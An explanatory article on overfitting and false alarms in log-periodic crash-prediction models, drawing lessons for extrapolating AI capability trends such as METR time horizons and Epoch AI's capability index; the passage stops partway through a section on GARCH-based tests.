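# Overfitting and False Alarms in Crash-Prediction Models, and the Lessons for Forecasting AI Progress

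## Crash fits, AI capability curves and false alarms: the basic ideas

Crash-prediction models use a market's past prices to estimate when a sharp fall is likely. The best known is the log-periodic power law (LPPL), a curve that rises faster and faster towards a specific date while oscillating at shorter and shorter intervals. Physicists proposed it in the 1990s by analogy with critical points in matter, where a tiny disturbance can have an enormous effect. Its defenders point to a mechanism behind the curve and to crashes predicted in advance. Its critics reply that anyone who fits such a flexible curve to a short, noisy price history will find the pattern whether or not it is there.

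Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) also fit curves to short histories. They plot the computing power that goes into AI models and the models' abilities, look for dates when progress sped up, and sometimes extend an accelerating curve to a date a few years away. Most of those predicted dates have not arrived. Crash prediction is about thirty years old, so many of its predicted dates have passed, and its record shows how forecasts of this general kind can fail.

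### How a crash fit works

The forecaster starts with a price series, such as the daily values of a stock index over several years of rising prices. A computer then adjusts the parameters of the LPPL curve, seven in the usual version, to make the gap between the curve and the prices as small as it can. One parameter is the critical time, t_c, the date beyond which the curve cannot continue. The forecaster reads this date as the most probable end of the bubble.

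A simplified example shows how oscillations can point to a date. Suppose that dips in a rising price come 80, 40, 20 and then 10 days apart. If each gap continues to be half the one before, the next gaps will last 5 days, 2.5 days, 1.25 days and so on. These gaps add up to no more than 10 days, however many there are, so all the remaining dips fall within 10 days of the latest one. The predicted crash comes at the end of those 10 days.

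*Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, by Laloux, Potters and colleagues, was an early and blunt critique of the method, in 1998. Co-author Jean-Philippe Bouchaud had co-written one of the first papers to report such patterns in markets. The group found no convincing theory for why crashes should be critical points, and too few crashes to test the idea. They also distrusted a seven-parameter fit to noisy data. A fit over a long period treats a small dip more than five years before a crash as causally connected to the crash, which they found hard to believe.

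### What AI forecasters plot

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) grows fivefold each year, doubling every 5.2 months. Its uncertainty range for growth since 2020 is four to six times a year.

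Compute is an input to AI development, so researchers measure what models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is poorly suited to tracking long trends because weak models all score near 0%, strong ones score near 100%, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has one number for its capability, and that each benchmark has one number for its difficulty and another for its slope, meaning how quickly scores climb as models improve. The expected score is then an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can estimate all the numbers together, which lets researchers compare two models that never took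 the same test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the ongoing version of this method, combines 41 benchmarks by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

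The third measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a skilled person a few seconds (which of four files is a shell script?) and the longest many hours. The researchers timed people on most of the tasks, ran AI models on the same ones, and fitted this curve for each model:

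probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-curve between 0 and 1 that equals one half at zero. The bracket is zero when t equals h, so h is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's fitted chance of success is one half. This length is called the model's 50% time horizon.

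A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

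Horizons are drawn on a logarithmic scale because they vary so widely. Kwa and colleagues measured horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). On an ordinary chart with o3 at a height of 11 centimetres, GPT-2 would sit a thirtieth of a millimetre above the axis, and every model before 2023 would look like zero. A logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same height, so exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth that bends upwards even on this scale is superexponential, meaning that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

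The ECI needs no such treatment. When Epoch AI launched it, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI and a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart describe much the same kind of progress. Both measures contain error. For time horizons, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the doubling time much steadier than the estimate for any single model.

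### Overfitting, false alarms and the tests for them

Overfitting means fitting a model to the noise in past data, so that it matches that data well but predicts poorly. In the invented figures below, the true value grows by 10 a year, and each observation is off by at most one. A forecaster who sees only years 1 to 5 fits a straight line, which has two parameters, and then a curve with a third parameter that lets it bend.

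| Year | Observed | Straight line | Curve with a third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 39 | 40 | 39.6 |
| 5 | 51 | 50 | 50.9 |
| 6 (new) | 61 | 60 | 63 |
| 7 (new) | 69 | 70 | 76 |

Over the first five years, the squared errors add up to 4 for the line and 1.4 for the curve. Over the two new years, they add up to 2 for the line and 53 for the curve. The curve's third parameter fitted noise in the first five years, when the first and last observations happened to be slightly high and their neighbours slightly low. A forecaster who trusted the curve would also have predicted an acceleration that never happened. Adding a parameter can never worsen the best fit to past data, so a close fit is weak evidence for a flexible curve.

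An out-of-sample test compares forecasts with data not used in the fitting, as with years 6 and 7. Laloux and colleagues ran one on a related method that forecasts next month's price from those of the last few months. On the American S&P 500 index from 1990 to early 1998, the version using three months of prices had a typical error of 10%, compared with 3.4% for guessing that the price would not change. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an AI example. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, which made the forecast look much too low.

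When there are no new data yet to test a model on, statisticians often use an information criterion, a score that rewards close fit and penalizes each parameter. Two are common: AIC, with a penalty of 2 points per parameter, and BIC, with a penalty per parameter equal to the natural logarithm of the number of observations. Neither is reliable for a very short series. In the table, the third parameter improves the fit term by 5.1 points, which exceeds the added penalty of 2 under AIC and 1.6 under BIC, so the wrong curve scores better on both.

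A forecaster can raise a false alarm, by warning of an event that doesn't happen, or miss an event, by giving no warning before it. In May 1995 Jean-Pierre Aguilar, one of Laloux's co-authors, spent a million dollars on options that would pay out if Japanese government bonds fell, because a log-periodic analysis had pointed to a crash at the end of that month. The bonds didn't crash, so the warning was a false alarm. Neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate means much alone, since a forecaster who warns of a crash every month will never miss one.

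How far to trust a warning also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 months contain a crash, and that a method gives a warning in 16 of those 20 months and in 98 (10%) of the other 980. It has caught 80% of the crashes, but only 16 of its 114 warnings, about 14%, were right. When events are rare, even a good method produces mostly false alarms. A handful of past cases is also too few to establish what share of crashes a method catches or what share of its warnings are right.

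### Has it changed, is it accelerating, and when?

Forecasters often conflate three claims about AI curves: that the trend has already changed, that growth is superexponential, and that something will happen on a specific date. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

A trend break is a date at which the slope or level of a trend changes. Suppose a capability takes 8 months to double, then 8 again, then 4, 4 and 4. Progress has become twice as fast, but growth is exponential on each side of the break, and nothing in the figures suggests a further speed-up. To establish a break, an analyst needs enough measurements on both sides. The analyst must also allow for having searched for the date, because someone free to try thirty dates will probably find one that looks good by chance. The speed-up that METR (2026) measured from 2024 onwards is a claimed trend break.

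Superexponential growth requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, for example from 8 months to 6, then 4.5, then 3.4. Two doubling times cannot distinguish this from a single break in the trend, so a longer series is needed. Whether growth looks superexponential also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives the example of METR's tasks, whose difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models that improved at a steady pace would show a burst of growth in their time horizons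 as they crossed that range.

Even real superexponential growth does not determine a date. If each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, starting from 8 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 32 months. This is a finite-time singularity, and the arithmetic is the same as for the shrinking gaps between dips in a price. With a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.75, the 32 months become about 53. If the doubling times instead shrink as 8 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, growth is still superexponential but there is no final date. A note by a co-author of the time-horizon paper, which METR published in January 2026, makes a similar point about a real forecasting model. There is little data on the parameter that sets how fast the doublings shorten, and changing it can move that model's date for an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

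A dated forecast does not require acceleration. Kwa and colleagues extended their straight line and projected that the time horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Such a forecast does require a clear definition of the event and a reason to think that the event will follow when the curve reaches a certain height. The best evidence for it is a record of earlier forecasts by the same method, including false alarms and misses, compared with the base rate.

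All three claims appeared within a week in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had roughly doubled over the past year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considered what would happen if the speed-up compounds, with better AI producing better AI sooner, and concluded that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Four days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

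Even if the measured doubling in pace is correct, the date could still be wrong. Cotra notes that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep up the new pace. Predicting a date from the faster trend therefore requires a theory of how AI speeds up research, much as the LPPL's defenders base their dates on a theory of how bubbles end.

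AI capability curves avoid some of the weaknesses of crash fits. A straight line on a logarithmic chart has two parameters, while the LPPL has seven. A forecaster who extends a trend also needs it only to continue, while a crash forecaster has to predict when it will collapse. The advantage shrinks with every break or bend the forecaster adds to the line. But AI forecasters have much less data. A stock index supplies thousands of daily prices, whereas Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models for six years of progress.

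## The log-periodic crash model and why its critical time is hard to pin down

The first papers on log-periodic patterns in markets argued by analogy with physics. *Crashes as Critical Points* (Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, 2000) turned the analogy into an economic model. Traders who copy one another make a crash increasingly likely, and investors who know of the danger stay in the market only if the price rises fast enough to compensate them. The resulting price path is the LPPL curve. This derivation matters to the dispute about overfitting because the curve's seven parameters are easier to justify if a mechanism produces the curve than if it was chosen for its flexibility.

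### Imitation and the crash hazard

Every trader in the model is in one of two states, which can stand for buying (+1) and selling (−1). At each moment trader i takes the state

s_i = sign(K × Σ s_j + σ × ε_i)

The sum runs over the states of the traders connected to i, and ε_i is a random draw from a normal distribution that affects trader i alone. K sets the strength of imitation and σ the strength of the random influence. The sign function turns a positive total into +1 and a negative one into −1. Suppose three of a trader's four neighbours are buying and one is selling, so the sum is 2. If K and σ both equal 1, the trader buys too unless the random draw falls below −2, which happens about 2% of the time. If K is only 0.1, the trader sells whenever the draw falls below −0.2, which happens 42% of the time.

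When imitation is weak, buyers and sellers roughly balance. As the strength of imitation, K, rises towards a critical value, K_c, traders who agree form larger clusters, and a small outside influence can push much of the market to one side. Physicists call this sensitivity the susceptibility and define it as the change in the average state per unit of outside influence. If the traders sit on a square grid, the susceptibility grows in proportion to (K_c − K)^(−7/4) and becomes infinite at K_c. This result comes from the physics of magnets, whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours. In this model, a crash is a moment of extreme order because everyone sells at once.

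The crash hazard, h(t), is the probability per unit of time that a crash happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Johansen and colleagues assume that imitation strengthens smoothly and reaches K_c at the critical time t_c. They also assume that the hazard follows the same kind of power law as the susceptibility:

h(t) ≈ B′ × (t_c − t)^(−α), with α between 0 and 1

Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, object that the original paper does not justify these assumptions. The theory gives the form of the law, but the forecaster has to estimate the exponent from prices. The grid's value of 7/4 can't be used because any α of 1 or more would send the price to infinity at t_c.

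Johansen and colleagues also derive the same law more briefly, without a network. They suppose that the hazard h grows at a rate proportional to h^δ. If δ were 1, the hazard would grow exponentially but stay finite at every date. If δ is 3, each doubling of the hazard makes it grow eight times as fast, so each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, and the hazard becomes infinite at a finite date.

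### A price that compensates for the danger

Suppose a crash would cut the price by 20%, and the chance of a crash on a given day is 0.1%. The expected loss is 0.02% a day, so the price must rise by about 0.02% on each day without a crash for an investor to break even on average. If the daily chance rises to 1%, the price must rise by about 0.2% a day. A rising chance of a crash therefore makes the price climb faster as long as no crash happens.

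In symbols, the price grows at the rate κ × h(t) before the crash, where κ is the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy. The model ignores dividends, interest and risk aversion, so the best forecast of tomorrow's price is always today's price. Economists call this the martingale condition. Adding up the growth over time gives the logarithm of the price:

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m, where m = 1 − α and B = −κB′/m

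B is negative, so the curve rises. As t approaches t_c, the log price approaches the finite value A while its slope becomes infinite.

The critical time, t_c, is the most probable moment for the crash because the hazard is highest then, but the crash can come earlier or not at all. Although the hazard becomes infinite at t_c, it rises so late that the total probability of a crash by that date stays below 100%. Johansen and colleagues' model requires some chance of no crash, because rational traders who knew a crash was certain by a particular date would sell beforehand and the bubble would unravel.

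The gap also makes the model hard to test on a single event. The model allows for a crash before t_c and for t_c to pass without a crash, so evidence against it has to come from the shape of the fitted curves or from a long record of forecasts.

### Why the oscillations shorten

A smooth power law is very difficult to distinguish from exponential growth over a few years of noisy prices, as Johansen and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore concentrated on a version of the model with oscillations, which comes from a different network of traders. The network starts with two linked traders. A diamond of four links then replaces that link, with the original traders at opposite corners and two new traders at the other corners. A smaller diamond replaces each of those four links, and so on. After many rounds, a few traders have very many connections and most have only two, a little like a market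 of pension funds and private investors.

A pure power law keeps its form at every magnification. If F(x) is 1/√x, for example, quadrupling x always halves F, tripling x always divides F by 1.73, and multiplying x by any other factor also changes F by a fixed ratio. The diamond network keeps its form only at certain magnifications, because each round of construction turns a whole link into a whole diamond, with no intermediate stage. This property, called discrete scale invariance, means that the rule F(λx) = δF(x) holds for a particular factor λ and its powers, but not for the factors between them.

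The functions that obey this weaker rule are power laws multiplied by something that repeats each time ln x increases by ln λ. The simplest repeating function is a cosine, so the simplest solution contains a cosine of ln x. With the time left, t_c − t, in place of x, the hazard oscillates as it rises. Adding up the hazard as before gives the full LPPL curve:

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m × [1 + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

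The cosine completes a cycle each time the remaining time shrinks by the factor λ = e^(2π/ω). If ω is about 9.1, this factor is 2, and each gap between dips is half the one before. A smaller ω spreads the dips out more. The average ω in a compilation of past crashes is 6.36, which gives a factor of 2.7.

| Parameter | What it does | What the theory requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sets the log price that the curve reaches at t_c | A finite value |
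| B | Sets the size of the rise towards A | Below 0 |
| C | Sets the size of the oscillations relative to the power-law term | Small enough to keep the hazard from going negative |
| t_c | Marks the end of the bubble and the most probable time of a crash | Later than the latest price, in a forecast |
| m | Sets how sudden the rise is: near 1 it is steady, near 0 it comes mostly just before t_c | Between 0 and 1 |
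| ω | Sets how quickly the oscillations repeat in the logarithm of the remaining time | No particular value |
| φ | Shifts the oscillations along, and depends on the unit of time | No particular value |

### A hazard below zero

The hazard cannot be negative because it measures a probability. Since the price in the model grows at κ times the hazard, the expected price can never fall before the crash. Actual prices can still fall because the model includes random noise, but the fitted curve represents the expected price, so it should never slope downwards.

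Large oscillations break this rule, because the curve then falls on the way from each peak to the next dip. To keep the hazard from going negative, C must satisfy

|C| ≤ m/√(m² + ω²)

With typical values of m = 0.33 and ω = 6.36, the limit is 0.052, so the oscillations can be no larger than about 5% of the power-law term.

Brée and Joseph used the rule to test the mechanism. Their own fit to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before its 1989 crash had oscillations of 0.195, above the limit of 0.104, and the curve sometimes fell. They then checked 30 fits that Johansen and Sornette had published in two papers in 2001. In 18 of them, including fits to the American markets before the crashes of 1929 and 1987, the curve fell at some point, which contradicts the theory. Brée and Joseph concluded that this was enough to reject the martingale condition as the mechanism behind the fits.

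The model's defenders conceded much of this. In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) replied to an earlier version of the critique and called the point "well taken and convincing". They wrote that most research at the time already applied the limit on C, which von Bothmer and Meister derived in 2003, and discarded fits that broke it. They also suggested that bubbles might come in several types, only some of which obey the martingale condition.

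The constraint removes the contradiction from new fits, but it also turns a prediction that could have failed into a requirement for accepting a fit, so the accepted fits no longer test the mechanism. Bubbles that break the martingale condition would need another derivation of the curve. Brée and Joseph raised a similar issue about m. They proposed leaving it free and rejecting the model whenever the best value was 1 or more. Sornette and colleagues saw merit in the idea, but answered that the closest fit alone is unreliable in noisy data, so a forecaster should insist on values that make financial sense.

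Forcing the hazard to stay positive may also cause missed crashes. Brée and Joseph report that von Bothmer and Meister applied this constraint, together with a range for ω, to three-year stretches of the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000. The method predicted only 65 of the 229 cases in which a crash followed within a year.

The model's defenders don't always enforce the limit strictly either. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, express it through a damping parameter, D, which is roughly the largest permitted oscillation divided by the actual one. D should be at least 1, but they accept fits down to about 0.8. They argue that the strict limit assumes a crash happens in a single instant, whereas real crashes last weeks or months, but the price formula makes the same assumption. Their two best fits to the Chinese bubble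 of 2015 had D values of 0.80 and 0.83, so even these curves implied a negative hazard at times.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

A fit that breaks the martingale condition could still be useful if it gave the right date. In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) studied how precisely a price history determines t_c.

The fitting program minimises the squared error between the curve and the prices. For a model with two parameters, we can picture the error as a landscape, where each location is a pair of parameter values, the height is the error, and the best fit is the lowest point. If that point lies in a long, narrow valley, the error rises sharply across the valley but hardly changes along its floor.

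The Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the squared error, describes how the landscape curves around the best fit. Its eigenvectors are the directions across and along the valley, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in those directions. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy. Suppose the error rises by 100x² + 0.01y² as the parameters x and y move away from their best values. Moving x by 0.1 raises the error by 1, and so does moving y by 10. The curvature is 10,000 times greater along x than along y, so y can move 100 times as far for the same loss of fit.

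Brée and colleagues fitted the model to the Hang Seng index over the 834 days before the 1987 crash. They started the search from 20,000 sets of parameter values and kept the best fit. The eigenvalues spanned nine orders of magnitude with log prices, from 41,600 down to 0.000019, and eleven with raw prices.

The parameters differ this much because they affect the curve differently. In the log-price fit, the stiffest direction was almost entirely B, which stretches the whole rise, so a small change in B moves the curve away from the prices everywhere. The sloppiest direction was almost entirely t_c, with a smaller, opposite change in the phase φ. A later critical time changes the curve mainly in the last weeks of data, and the other parameters can offset most of that change.

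In a made-up example, a forecaster has 500 days of prices, ending 60 days before the true critical time, and ω is 6.36. If the forecaster moves t_c ten days later, raises ω to 6.77 and lowers φ by 2.74 radians, the new oscillations stay within 4% of a cycle of the old ones throughout the 500 days. Changes in A, B and m can absorb most of the difference in the smooth part of the curve. With ordinary market noise added, the two curves would be nearly impossible to tell apart, though their critical times differ by ten days.

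The figure of nine orders of magnitude depends on the units, so it should not be taken too literally. Counting t_c in years instead of days would multiply the curvature along t_c by 365², or about 133,000, without making the date any more certain. But changing the units cannot remove the trade-off in the example.

Brée and colleagues found widely separated eigenvalues for every crash they fitted, not just 1987. In three Hang Seng crashes, the separation persisted throughout the final 150 days. They believe this separation explains why adding or deleting a single price can change whether a fit indicates a bubble.

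Johansen and colleagues ran into this problem themselves when they cut back the S&P 500 series before the 1987 crash and refitted the curve, restoring about two months of data at a time. The exponent and the frequency held fairly steady from about a year before the crash, but the critical time did not. It tended to come out too late, and even the full series gave several possible dates. Their theory predicts late estimates because a crash can come before t_c, where the model ends, but this does not explain why a single price history gave several dates.

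Johansen and colleagues had hoped that a fit could "lock in" on the oscillations and estimate t_c from their increasing frequency. Brée and colleagues fitted the model to real data without the oscillations, by setting C to zero, and found that the estimates of t_c were only slightly less precise. The main difficulty therefore seems to be fitting any curve with a singularity, which would include those that some forecasters fit to AI time horizons.

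### Many windows, one history

Early papers reported a single fit and a single date. Later ones refit the curve many times with different start and end points for the data, and reported a range covering the middle 60% of the resulting dates. Brée and colleagues object that such a range isn't guaranteed to mean anything. The dates spread out because t_c is sloppy, but the size of the spread need not match the real uncertainty.

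The windows overlap, so they share most of their noise. A pollster who interviews 1,000 people, then recalculates the result 50 times while leaving out a different 20 people each time, will get 50 very similar answers. If the sample happens to include too many supporters of one party, all 50 will be wrong in the same direction. Fifty windows that start a week apart but end on the same day have the same problem, because a chance run of good days near the end enters every fit and can shift all 50 dates together. To measure the uncertainty, the forecaster would need to know how t_c would have varied if the same bubble had come with different noise, but there is only one price record of each bubble.

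A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Zhou and Sornette (2009), in *A case study of speculative financial bubbles*, fitted the curve to South African share prices and found that t_c was "very robust" to the choice of starting date. That is good evidence that t_c did not depend on an arbitrary starting date. But because only the start moved, every window still included the final months, which matter most for t_c.

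Brée and colleagues thought the published ranges were very likely too narrow, because they were tighter than the errors in a favourable simulation where the LPPL curve was true by construction. They recommended using Bayesian methods designed for sloppy models to calculate how probable each combination of parameters is, instead of relying on the scatter of best fits.

### What better calibration fixes

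Sornette and colleagues replied that "sloppiness is real" but denied that it was a problem for a forecaster with the right methods. They recommended a taboo search, which explores widely and records the regions it has visited to avoid searching them again. A standard local method then refines the best candidates. The forecaster keeps many good fits instead of one and repeats the process with many starting dates. They also questioned the 834-day window, since the basic formula can drift out of step with prices over long periods and may need extra terms.

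They address the problem of shared noise most directly with a bootstrap. The forecaster fits the curve once, cuts the leftover errors into blocks of, say, 25 days, shuffles the blocks and adds them back to the curve. Each shuffle gives an artificial history with similar noise in a different order, and refitting the model to each history shows how much t_c varies. This is a much better way to measure the uncertainty in t_c than shifting the window. But every artificial history contains an LPPL bubble because it is built from the fitted curve, so the bootstrap can only estimate how wrong the date might be if the bubble is real, not test whether it is.

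The older method's search could also fail. Once the program has chosen t_c, m, ω and φ, it can find the best A, B and C exactly by solving three linear equations. But it still has to search for the first four parameters, and the error has many local minima where the search can get stuck. Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, acknowledged that neither taboo search nor its alternatives guaranteed the best solution. They also warned that fitting the formula always produces some result, and recalled John von Neumann's joke that with four parameters he could fit an elephant.

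Their remedy uses a school identity for the cosine of a sum. The oscillating part of the curve, BC cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ), equals

C₁ cos(ω ln(t_c − t)) + C₂ sin(ω ln(t_c − t)), with C₁ = BC cos φ and C₂ = −BC sin φ

C₁ and C₂ now contain the phase, and the program can find them, along with A and B, by solving linear equations. It then has to search only for t_c, m and ω. The landscape becomes much smoother, usually with a single low point when the model suits the data. On six-month stretches of the Shanghai index between 1999 and 2011, the researchers never found more than three low points within the permitted ranges, and they needed at most 20 short searches to locate them. The scheme is still in use. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies it to the Iranian stock market.

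The new scheme makes the best fit easy to find and reproduce, which removes one source of erratic dates, but it does not make the data more informative about t_c. Rewriting the formula leaves the set of possible curves unchanged, so the smallest achievable error for any given t_c is the same as before. Two dates that fit almost equally well under the old formula are therefore still hard to tell apart.

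Filimonov and Sornette's procedure does, however, let forecasters see the problem. It can fix t_c at each possible date in turn, find the best values of everything else, and plot the resulting error against the date. Filimonov and colleagues did this for the Shanghai index, using the 180 days up to 12 June 2015, the day the market peaked. The best fit put the end of the bubble on 7 July, with a squared error of 0.0597. A second low point, on 18 June, had an error of 0.0604, only about 1% higher. The market began falling before the better-fitting date and was down 32% by 8 July. The fit had an ω of 7.18 at the later date and 5.85 at the earlier one, the same trade-off between date and frequency as in the made-up case above.

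Filimonov and colleagues wrote that estimates of t_c had generally been "quite unstable", and proposed reporting a range of dates based on a modified profile likelihood. This method also refits the other parameters for each date, but it penalises dates whose good fit depends on finely tuning those parameters. For Shanghai it slightly favoured 18 June, although the two dates remained almost equally likely. The range of acceptable dates was very broad. Fitting different lengths of price history also gave different dates, which the researchers attributed to the LPPL being only an approximation of how prices move. A likelihood calculated within the model cannot fully account for that error.

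By then the model's defenders had carried out their own Hessian analysis. In *Birth or Burst of Financial Bubbles*, Demos, Zhang and Sornette (2015) studied four historical bubbles and many artificial ones, and found "overwhelming evidence" that the data determine a bubble's beginning much better than its end. This finding agrees with the critics' view of t_c. In simulations by both camps, the typical error in t_c was between a third and a half of the time remaining.

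Demos and colleagues also found that the data determine m and ω tightly, and took this as support for the model. This is weak support, because a wrong model can also have tightly determined parameters. For example, a straight line fitted to a steadily curving series can have a very well-determined slope.

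## Tests on artificial data

Nobody knows for certain whether a bubble in real prices followed an LPPL curve. When researchers generate artificial price histories, they choose whether to include the pattern and when its critical time falls. They can then measure how accurately a fit estimates a known critical time, and how often it finds the pattern in data that don't contain it.

### Dating a bubble that follows the curve

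Brée and colleagues used artificial data to measure what the sloppiness of t_c does to a forecast. They took an LPPL curve that imitates the Hang Seng index before its 1987 crash and added noise:

price(t) = LPPL curve(t) + 25 × η(t), with η(t) = 0.94 × η(t − 1) + ε(t)

The term ε(t) is drawn anew each day from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each day's noise is 94% of the previous day's plus 25ε(t), so a disturbance halves in about 11 days, and the price is typically about 73 points from the curve. The researchers chose 25 and 0.94 to match the noise around the actual index. They generated 1,000 such series and refitted the curve as each one grew longer.

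The average estimate of t_c across all 1,000 series converged to the true value about 60 trading days before t_c. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time remaining until t_c.

With 60 trading days left, the standard deviation is therefore 30 days. The errors roughly follow a normal distribution, so about two thirds of forecasters would name a date between 30 and 90 days ahead. A range that covers 95% of them has to run from 1 to 119 days ahead, or almost six months. Brée and colleagues put the 80% range at 20 days either side of the true date, but with a standard deviation of 30 days that range would hold only about half the estimates. The 80% range is about 38 days either side, which strengthens their case that the ranges in published forecasts were too narrow.

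A forecaster knows only that the fit gives 60 days, not how many days remain. If the standard deviation is also half the remaining time for more distant crashes, an estimate of 60 days falls within the middle 80% of estimates for any true value between 37 and 167 days. The range extends further above 60 than below it because the errors are larger when the crash is further away.

These figures come from a favourable case. The prices follow an LPPL curve, and Brée and colleagues chose the 1987 crash because the curve fits it better than it fits other crashes. The noise also keeps pulling the price back to the curve. If the daily disturbances accumulated instead, the price would typically be about 720 points from the curve after 834 days, ten times as far as with the noise used.

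Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) got much better results in *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, which studied whether the LPPL could forecast failures in communication networks. When they hid an LPPL curve in artificial network measurements, fits made 400 time steps before t_c missed it by only about 6 steps. An error of half the remaining time would have been 200 steps. The kind of noise probably explains much of the difference. Measurement noise that changes independently at each step averages out over a long series, whereas market noise that lingers for weeks can look like part of an oscillation.

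### Patterns in random walks

A random walk has no pattern to find, because each day's change is independent of all earlier changes, but it can still look log-periodic. Its level is the sum of its past changes, so a chance run of rises followed by a run of falls leaves a broad hump, which a flexible curve can fit as an oscillation.

Feigenbaum and Freund proposed log-periodic patterns before crashes in *Discrete Scaling in Stock Markets Before Crashes* (1995), at about the same time as Sornette and his co-workers. Feigenbaum and Freund later tested the idea against a random walk, and Feigenbaum describes the experiment in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001). They defined a log-periodic spell and found three in the real market between 1980 and 1994, and 17 in a simulated random walk of 10,000 days.

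The simulation produced one spell per 590 days, against one per about 1,200 trading days in the market. The pattern therefore appeared by pure chance about twice as often as it did in the market, although three real spells are too few to conclude much from the difference. The evidence for a link with crashes was that the average wait between a spell and the next crash was substantially shorter in the real market than in the simulation. The market average also rests on only three spells, and Feigenbaum calls the definition of a spell ad hoc.

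Feigenbaum also used random walks to assess a standard significance test. The test checked whether the oscillations in the best fit to daily changes in the logarithm of the S&P 500, from January 1980 to September 1987, were larger than chance would produce. Their t-statistic (estimated size divided by standard error) was 4.5. The usual formula puts the probability of getting so large a value by chance far below 1 in 1,000, yet one of Feigenbaum's 20 simulated random walks gave a value at least as large. With the data cut off in June 1986, the formula gave a probability of about 1 in 1,000, but five of the 20 random walks matched the real result.

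The usual formula is wrong here mainly because it applies only when the analyst has chosen the shape of the oscillations beforehand. The program instead searched for the best-fitting frequency, critical time and other values, and did the same for each random walk. The gap between the two sets of odds is a direct but rough measure of overfitting, since a result of one in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

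In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen (2001) replied that Feigenbaum had discarded the most informative data, those closest to the critical time, t_c. The cut was severe, coming 16 months before the crash, whereas their own predictions used data up to within a few months of t_c. They also cited simulations by Huang and colleagues, who found that adding up random changes does not create false log-periodicity in regularly spaced data such as daily prices. But Feigenbaum and Freund's random walk was also regularly spaced and produced 17 spells, so how often chance creates the pattern evidently depends on how the analyst defines it.

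### From 66 qualifying fits to two

Real markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods, which a simple random walk does not. Economists often describe this with a GARCH process, in which the typical size of today's move depends on the size of recent ones:

r_t = μ + σ_t × z_t, with σ_t² = c + a(r_{t−1} − μ)² + b × σ_{t−1}²

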